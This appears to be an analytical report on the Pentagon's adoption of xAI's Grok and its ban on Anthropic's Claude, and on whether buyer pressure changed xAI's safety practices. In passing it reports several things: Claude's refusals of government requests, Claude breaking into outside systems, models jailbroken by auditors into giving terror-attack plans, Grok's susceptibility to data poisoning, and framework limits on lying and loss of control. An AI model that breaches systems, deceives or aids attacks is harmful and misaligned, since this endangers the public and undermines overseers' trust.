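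xAI then joined the July 2025 group late, according to a former defence employee who spoke to NBC News. The Pentagon announced the award six days after the Hitler posts. It had probably finished most of the paperwork by then, so the timing doesn't show that officials weighed the posts and dismissed them. They could have waited, though, as Microsoft did when it held back Grok 4 for testing.

The award is less likely to have been a favour to Musk because he was feuding with Trump when the Pentagon announced it. But officials might have added xAI in the spring, when Musk still worked for the White House, and then seen no reason to remove the company.

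According to a Wall Street Journal report that Warren quoted, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI also circulated memos warning about Grok's safety. He later stepped down, partly because he felt that safety and governance "had become an afterthought". On 23 February 2026 Axios reported that the Pentagon and xAI had agreed to use Grok in classified systems. xAI accepted *all lawful uses*, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything legal, with no further limits set by the developer.

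Senator Warren, who had questioned the award in September 2025, wrote to Hegseth again on 15 March 2026. She asked him for the new agreement and his department's communications with Musk. She also asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through the testing it normally requires of its purchases, and what would stop Grok from contributing to a wrong decision about a target. She set a deadline of 30 March. The Pentagon still went ahead with Grok.

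On 31 August Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon built the platform to give more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors access to approved models. Grok and ChatGPT had both received Impact Level 5 authorisation, the Pentagon's highest for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Impact Level 5, like FedRAMP authorisation, mainly concerns data protection.

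Grok reached GenAI.mil 231 days after Hegseth said it would run inside the Pentagon's network. ChatGPT, whose arrival the Pentagon had announced in February, went live on the same day as Grok, even though OpenAI's model had no similar scandal. The delay therefore probably had more to do with the platform than with either company's reputation.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had a much longer record with the military. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials had praised Claude's performance, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

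Anthropic was willing to do military work. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, which its ordinary terms restricted more tightly. The Pentagon terms always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

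Anthropic justified the limit on weapons mostly as a manufacturer would, by warning that its product was unsafe for that use. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

Anthropic justified the limit on surveillance partly by arguing that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". No analyst could read a million people's scattered records and assemble a profile of each, but a model could, and a law written with human analysts in mind might not forbid it. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would make some lawful uses unsafe.

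Both limits are *safety restrictions*, which a developer sets in advance to forbid certain uses of its product and prevent harm, whereas a lapse is a failure to prevent harm. A developer can have both, and a restriction doesn't prove that the product is good, but buyers have different reasons to object to each.

Anthropic had little means of enforcing its restrictions. It could not see what the military asked Claude, so it would probably have learned from news reports if the Pentagon had broken the rules. Once the military had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or switch it off.

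### The case against a supplier's limits

The Pentagon held that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a company should not add rules of its own. Hegseth applied this view on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all the department's contracts for AI services.

Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool that a mission depends on. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business.

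Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders told the military in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer with minutes to act can't wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

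This is a good argument for choosing another supplier, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but can't remove Anthropic's board. Amodei seems to have accepted the point, since he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a different model. The argument is a much weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a danger, because a supplier that says in advance what it won't do is easier to plan around than one whose model fails without warning.

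### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, the day after news of xAI's classified deal. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 pm on 27 February. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

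Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published its report on the government's internal warnings about Grok the same day.

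A *supply-chain risk designation* is a formal finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it bars the supplier from certain government work. Congress created the version Hegseth cited because it worried that an adversary might sabotage military computer systems. Michael wrote the Pentagon's justification, a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. He argued that Anthropic could tamper with its model, and that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him they were "very close".

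Civilian agencies obeyed Trump at once. GSA announced that it "stands with the President" and suspended Claude on USAi the same day, although it had taken weeks to exclude Grok the previous summer. The federal personnel office also blocked Claude that day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons stockpile ordered staff to stop work that used Anthropic's models.

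### Two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different supply-chain laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

| What the government did | What it covered | Latest ruling | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Use of Claude by any federal agency | Unlawful for agencies to carry out (San Francisco, 27 August) | Possible government appeal |
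| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful (San Francisco, 27 August) | Possible government appeal |
| Designation under the older law | Claude in the Pentagon's national security systems | Unlawful (San Francisco, 27 August) | Possible government appeal |
| Designation under a 2018 law | Claude in the Pentagon and in contractors' work for it | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, 25 September) | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

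In San Francisco, Lin called the government's measures "illegal and baseless". She ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it had changed its accusation. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk of something harmful in a future version.

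She also pointed out that several agencies were working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it had offered for cybersecurity. According to news reports that April, NASA and the NSA had begun using it. Agencies do not normally seek help securing their software from a company they suspect of sabotage.

Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic but objected to the accompanying punishment. She ruled that GSA and seven other civilian agencies had also acted unlawfully when they carried out Trump's order.

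The Washington appeals court sided with the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, rather than over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

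The two courts' accounts of Claude's refusals may be compatible. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A general might still reasonably worry about a model that comes from the same developer and sometimes refuses requests.

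The judges were also concerned that Claude is opaque. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao described it as a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description fits Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT just as well, so the same concern would justify designating them too. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

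The courts differ less on what started the dispute than their rulings suggest. The Washington judges had already declined to suspend the designation in April, and their order named Anthropic's refusal as "the impetus for the determination", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That account also traces the dispute to what Anthropic would not permit rather than to any harm Claude had done.

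Anthropic asked the full Washington court for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the other case, Weinger (2026) expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). An earlier appeal, against Lin's temporary order of March, was on hold until the Washington court ruled.

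For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. Civilian agencies can buy Claude.

### What the ban cost

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, it would have paid Anthropic $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of the $17 billion the company took in during the third quarter of 2026.

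Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was a far bigger threat. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, so the ban, taken literally, would have stopped them from selling Claude or renting computers to Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against its figures.

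The fear spread beyond defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the consequences of being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Investors raised similar concerns. These customers and partners were reacting to what the government might do to them, and nothing suggests that they had begun to doubt Claude's safety.

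The large cloud companies did not abandon Anthropic. Amazon continued to sell Claude on Bedrock. According to the court records in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, four technology trade associations whose members include big cloud providers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. SpaceX, one of the Pentagon's most important contractors and by then the owner of Grok, later rented computing power to Anthropic.

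Lin had suspended the ban on 26 March, four weeks after Hegseth announced it, which made all this much safer for them. It is unclear what Amazon would have done if forced to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. When the government told Lin that Anthropic's valuation had risen anyway, she replied that her order had limited the damage.

The September ruling has revived some of the pressure. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling doesn't require that, but a contractor with a large Pentagon business and a small Claude subscription may decide that keeping the two apart isn't worth the effort.

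The dispute also created work for the Pentagon, which had to replace a model it had built into many of its systems. It had planned to finish by the end of August. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean summary, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

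Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir runs Maven, the military data system in which Claude had sorted and analysed intelligence. The company depends heavily on Pentagon business, so Sankar was unlikely to announce a problem. Michael went further and said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster than both".

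One official sounded less pleased, telling Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison isn't a fair test of Claude against Grok.

GSA has since reinstated Claude. By November 2026, civil servants could use Claude on USAi, but apparently not Grok. Soldiers could use Grok on GenAI.mil, where Claude was not available.

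### Why the Pentagon chose as it did

The Pentagon may value freedom of use more than a clean safety record. Hegseth's January order supports this, since it covered what the Pentagon could do with a model and applied to every supplier, whatever the model's record. xAI accepted the term and was allowed into classified systems. Contract records also support it. The Intercept reported, in an article that Biddle links to, that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI "Designed to Rarely Say No". Asking for fewer refusals means asking the developer to loosen a safeguard, although intelligence analysts have legitimate reasons to ask questions about bombs and poisons that an ordinary chatbot would refuse to answer.

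This explains the choice of suppliers well, but not the severity of the punishment, because the Pentagon could have gained all the freedom it wanted by ending the contract. It didn't need to stop a maker of military boots from using Claude for its payroll. The Pentagon also seems to have accepted some safeguards from OpenAI, which announced a deal within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon objected only to safeguards that could restrict what it did.

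Michael gives a different reason for the changes. He thinks the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic, because the leading developer changes from month to month. That is sensible, and it helps explain why the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT and, despite its record, Grok. But it doesn't explain why Claude had to leave, since a department that wants more suppliers would normally keep the one it has while it adds others.

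Older studies found that the Pentagon went easy on its most influential contractors. xAI wasn't one of them in July 2025, but since February 2026 it has belonged to SpaceX, which launches many of the military's satellites. The Pentagon could drop Grok and still buy launches from SpaceX, but an official who needs a launch may prefer not to suggest it.

Politics best explains how the government treated Anthropic after it refused. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology, announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the justification, and extended it to agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic over its terms. Lin read this as an attempt to make an example of a critic. The Washington majority disagreed about the motive, but it was reviewing only the narrower designation under the 2018 law, which the disputed contract term more plausibly explains.

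Politics explains less about the Pentagon's treatment of Grok. Favouritism is a poor explanation for xAI's July 2025 award, because Musk was feuding with Trump at the time. It better explains Hegseth's promotion of Grok at a SpaceX site in January 2026, but xAI had also agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI and Google got onto the same platform without Musk's connections.

### The restriction cost more than the lapse

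The Pentagon penalized Anthropic heavily for a safety restriction but didn't visibly penalize several safety lapses. Grok's posts about Hitler didn't stop the contract, and its January 2026 images undressing people didn't stop the classified deal a month later. Claude had no comparable scandal when Hegseth excluded it. Claude's break-ins to outside systems began to come to light at the end of July, five months after the ban. They would have made a better safety case against Anthropic than anything in Michael's memo.

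The older finding that customers punish harm to themselves far more than harm to outsiders may partly explain the Pentagon's behavior. Grok's posts insulted strangers, while Anthropic's limits restricted the Pentagon itself. The limits were the bigger nuisance for the Pentagon, so a buyer could act as it did without any political motive.

But by the same rule, the Pentagon should have been alarmed by the warnings that Grok was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, since an attack on a military model would harm the military itself. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. The Pentagon may have fixed Grok's weaknesses or limited what Grok can access, and Warren asked about this. Without an answer, it looks as though the Pentagon overlooked a danger to itself as well as the harm to other people.

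## Whether pressure from buyers changed xAI's safety practice

Buyers penalized xAI mildly for Grok's record. Microsoft's customers waited 82 days for Grok 4, and GSA took Grok off the Schedule for a few weeks and still seems to keep it off USAi. Even mild penalties could do some good if they pushed xAI to fix its product. xAI has changed a fair amount since July 2025, but it is hard to tell what caused each change.

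### How to recognise a buyer's influence

Suppose a bank refuses to sign a contract until a developer's model stops insulting customers, and two months later the developer releases a version that doesn't insult them. The bank probably deserves some credit, because the change followed its demand and matched it. It would deserve less if a new law had required the same fix, newspapers had been calling for it, or the developer had already scheduled it.

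The bank's success may not help anyone else. Retraining the model is slow and expensive, but it can improve every product built on it. The developer also surrounds the model with a system prompt, filters and limits on who can use which features, and adding a filter for one customer is much cheaper than retraining. The bank may therefore get its filter while people who use the same model on X get no added protection.

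### What xAI did

| Date | What xAI did | Did a buyer ask for it? | Whom it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok's prompt | No known request | Users of Grok on X |
| 9 July 2025 | Released Grok 4 without a safety report | No buyer is known to have insisted on one | Everyone |
| 14 July 2025 | Launched Grok for Government | Probably | Government customers |
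| 15 July 2025 | Announced changes to Grok 4's prompt and published them | No known request | Users of the public chatbot |
| 20 August 2025 | Published a risk framework and, at about the same time, its first model card | No known request, though members of Congress had asked about testing | All xAI's models, on paper |
| September 2025 | Worked with Microsoft on "responsible design" | Yes | Azure customers, and possibly others |
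| 31 December 2025 | Issued a new framework | No known request; a California law required one | All xAI's models, on paper |
| January 2026 | Restricted sexualised pictures of real people | No known request; regulators were investigating | X users and some app users |
| By February 2026 | Reportedly promised the White House fixes | Yes | Unknown |
| 30 June 2026 | Revised the framework to follow an EU code | No known request | All xAI's models, on paper |

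The quickest changes were to Grok's prompts, and buyers had little reason to ask for them, because businesses usually write their own. In July xAI changed Grok 4's prompt to fix the two faults it had acknowledged, then posted the details on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The changes reached the public product, and bad publicity is the most likely cause, as it was when xAI first published Grok's prompt in May. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders find faults, but it is no substitute for testing the prompt before millions of people use it.

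### A safety report six weeks late

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. It released Grok 4 without doing so, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

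The Pentagon gave xAI its contract during those weeks without a public safety report to read. Any buyer could have demanded one privately, but xAI didn't need to publish one to win the deal.

The timing of events in August is the best evidence that a buyer influenced xAI. GSA launched USAi without Grok on 14 August, xAI published its framework on 20 August, and agencies could order Grok again on 29 August. xAI may have hoped that the framework would help get Grok relisted. But Gruenbaum's email relisting Grok cited the White House rather than anything xAI had published.

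xAI had also been working on the document since long before the scandal. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, the company named the tests it planned to use but left the pass marks for later, printing "X%" where a limit should have been. It then missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported that May. After the Hitler posts, members of Congress asked xAI how it tested updates and prevented antisemitic output, and wanted answers by 11 August, according to Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). The framework came nine days after that deadline.

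The contents of the framework don't match the concerns of an embarrassed buyer, or those of the lawmakers. xAI (2025) concentrated on catastrophes, such as a weapon or cyberattack that kills more than a hundred people or does over $1 billion of damage, and on models that escape human control. It set no limit for hateful posts. The two limits it did set were:

- Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
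- Grok must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

A model that lied 49% of the time on the MASK benchmark would meet the framework's limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk and that xAI did not seem to be thinking seriously about catastrophe. Still, a weak limit that outsiders can check is more useful than the unspecified "X%" of February.

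### Laws explain the later documents better

xAI replaced its framework on 31 December 2025, the day before California's law on the most powerful AI models took effect. The law requires large developers to publish such a framework and to explain how they use national, international and industry standards. xAI (2025) cited one of each: risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency; the international standard ISO 42001; and practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It also stated that it complied with the law.

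Some of this resembles what the Pentagon's AI office had wanted when it turned xAI away under Biden. According to The Wall Street Journal, the office's concerns included that xAI did not follow federal standards for responsible AI, did too little red-teaming, and had trained Grok on data that was hard to trace. By December 2025, xAI was citing a federal standard and the industry's red-teaming methods. But it had already had its Pentagon contract for five months, so it no longer needed to satisfy those objections to win one.

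xAI kept publishing safety reports on new models, including xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers misuse, loss of control and the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The framework of June 2026 took its main risk categories from the EU's code of practice. xAI (2026) promised a full assessment at least once a year and made an acceptable level of risk a condition of release. It also dropped the numerical limits of August 2025, leaving outsiders less able to tell when a model had failed.

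Buyers may have had more influence on xAI's data security. As of August 2025, xAI had promised only "appropriate" protection against thieves who did not work for a government. By June 2026 it was basing its security on NIST 800-171, a standard for companies that hold sensitive government information, and on SOC 2 audits. Corporate and government buyers routinely ask for such evidence. No particular buyer is known to have demanded it from xAI, but xAI's practice matches buyers' usual demands much more closely on security than on hateful posts. Better security also protects people who use the public chatbot, but it does not stop the chatbot from insulting people.

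### Three buyers with a say

xAI launched its government products with a promise of engineers who held US security clearances, Fortune (2025) reported. Katie Miller, who worked for xAI and was married to one of Trump's senior aides, promoted Grok as the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government". The cleared engineers and the later security approvals were real responses to a buyer's rules, but they did nothing for users of X.

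Microsoft's work with xAI in September 2025 is better evidence because it concerned the model's behavior and followed bad test results and a delay. In its announcement, Microsoft told customers that "we continue to harden the model and disclose new safety scores".

It is unclear whether xAI retrained Grok 4 or only helped Microsoft add safeguards around it. Microsoft's content filter and fixed safety prompt applied to its own customers.

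Even less is known about the fixes xAI reportedly promised the White House. In March 2026, Warren (2026) asked in *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in classified systems* whether the Pentagon had required xAI to address the concerns GSA and the NSA had raised, and how each had been addressed. No public answer is known, and xAI has not published a list of fixes that would let anyone check the promise.

### The public product after July

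Six months after the Hitler posts, Grok was editing photos on X to undress strangers. This suggests that xAI had not learned from those posts to test public features before releasing them. It doesn't prove that xAI had failed to improve its text model, because different software produces Grok's text and images.

The fixes followed the law quite closely. X announced that it would block the images where they were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that users in the United States could still make them in the app after the announcement. If xAI had become more concerned about safety in general, it would presumably have blocked them for Americans too.

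In June 2026 a WIRED investigation found that Grok was still hosting explicit images of famous women made without their consent. xAI removed the links the reporters had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Removing known links is necessary, but this approach relies on journalists to find the images.

xAI described its enforcement more favourably in July, when it sued a Grok user whom it accused of making sexual images of children. It told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. Masnick and Bode, in *Grok stories*, quote these figures but point out that Musk had joked about Grok's bikini pictures and drawn attention to them. The figures suggest a serious effort to catch offenders.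 They also suggest that many people were still trying to misuse the tool, and perhaps succeeding. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, so the reports aren't evidence that buyers had any influence.

### The engineer's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who helped train Grok, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. According to *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026), he had warned that Grok could discriminate against people and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Kim mostly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left xAI, rather than Musk.

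The complaint also contains some evidence in xAI's favour. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reported that Kim worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and its tendency to discriminate after the Hitler posts. Someone at xAI was therefore examining the model itself that summer, as well as its prompt.

If Kim's account is right, xAI dropped one of the people doing that work in the same month it was helping Microsoft make Grok safer for Azure. xAI would also have broken its August framework within weeks, because the framework promised to protect employees who reported that the company was not following it.

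These are one side's claims. Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes as a think tank. He sued days before SpaceX's share sale, when bad publicity would hurt most. xAI and SpaceX had not responded publicly when Mullick's article appeared.

### Did Grok get safer?

Microsoft's ratings come closest to repeated measurements by one tester, and they barely changed between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3. But they compare Grok with other models, so Grok would have kept the same poor rating if it had improved at the same pace as its rivals.

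Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the public version of Grok in its app, on its website and through its X account. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published that January, rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised Grok's age checks and moderation. This is a single assessment made during the image scandal, so it can't show a trend.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring of 2026. Its staff got all four to help plan a terrorist attack in under 12 hours, despite some refusals, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO hid which model gave which answers, so its report doesn't show how Grok compared with the others. All four developers said their products had improved since.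 The result suggests that buyers could not have escaped the problem by choosing one of the other three models over Grok.

### Safer for the buyer only?

The evidence is consistent with a pattern in which buyers get protection for themselves, while the public product changes mainly in response to scandals and laws. xAI's policy allows for this. In both its August 2025 and June 2026 frameworks, xAI wrote that consumer features on mobile apps may differ from those for "sophisticated businesses". In August 2025 it also said that Grok's activity on X let it evaluate the model in the real world, and that it watched for problems there and responded quickly. If this works as described, people on X encounter some faults first, and paying customers benefit from the fixes.

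The best argument against this view is that all these products share models. If Microsoft's complaints led xAI to retrain Grok 4, everyone who used it benefited, not only Azure customers. Microsoft did write of hardening "the model", and the lack of a warning on Grok 4.6 could mean that the work eventually succeeded.

That argument is less convincing because testers did not find that the unprotected model had improved. In early 2026, months after the joint work, GSA's team still found Grok unsafe without added protections, and Microsoft's warnings continued with Grok 4.3 that spring. Either the work had gone mostly into the safeguards, or it had changed the model too little to matter. The narrower view is therefore more likely to be right for the period up to Grok 4.3. There is too little evidence to judge Grok 4.6.

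Some customers may not have been able to demand anything from xAI. The company reportedly pressed banks to buy Grok subscriptions if they wanted a role in SpaceX's share sale, according to AIChief's *Feds Slam Grok's Poor Quality*, a repost of a Verge article. A bank that subscribed to earn fees from the sale is unlikely to cancel over safety concerns.

Other buyers may want fewer safeguards. In August 2025 xAI reserved the right to give vetted users, including large companies under contract, answers that it would refuse to give the public. The Journal reported that US officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A military customer that values this could press xAI to make Grok refuse such roles less often.
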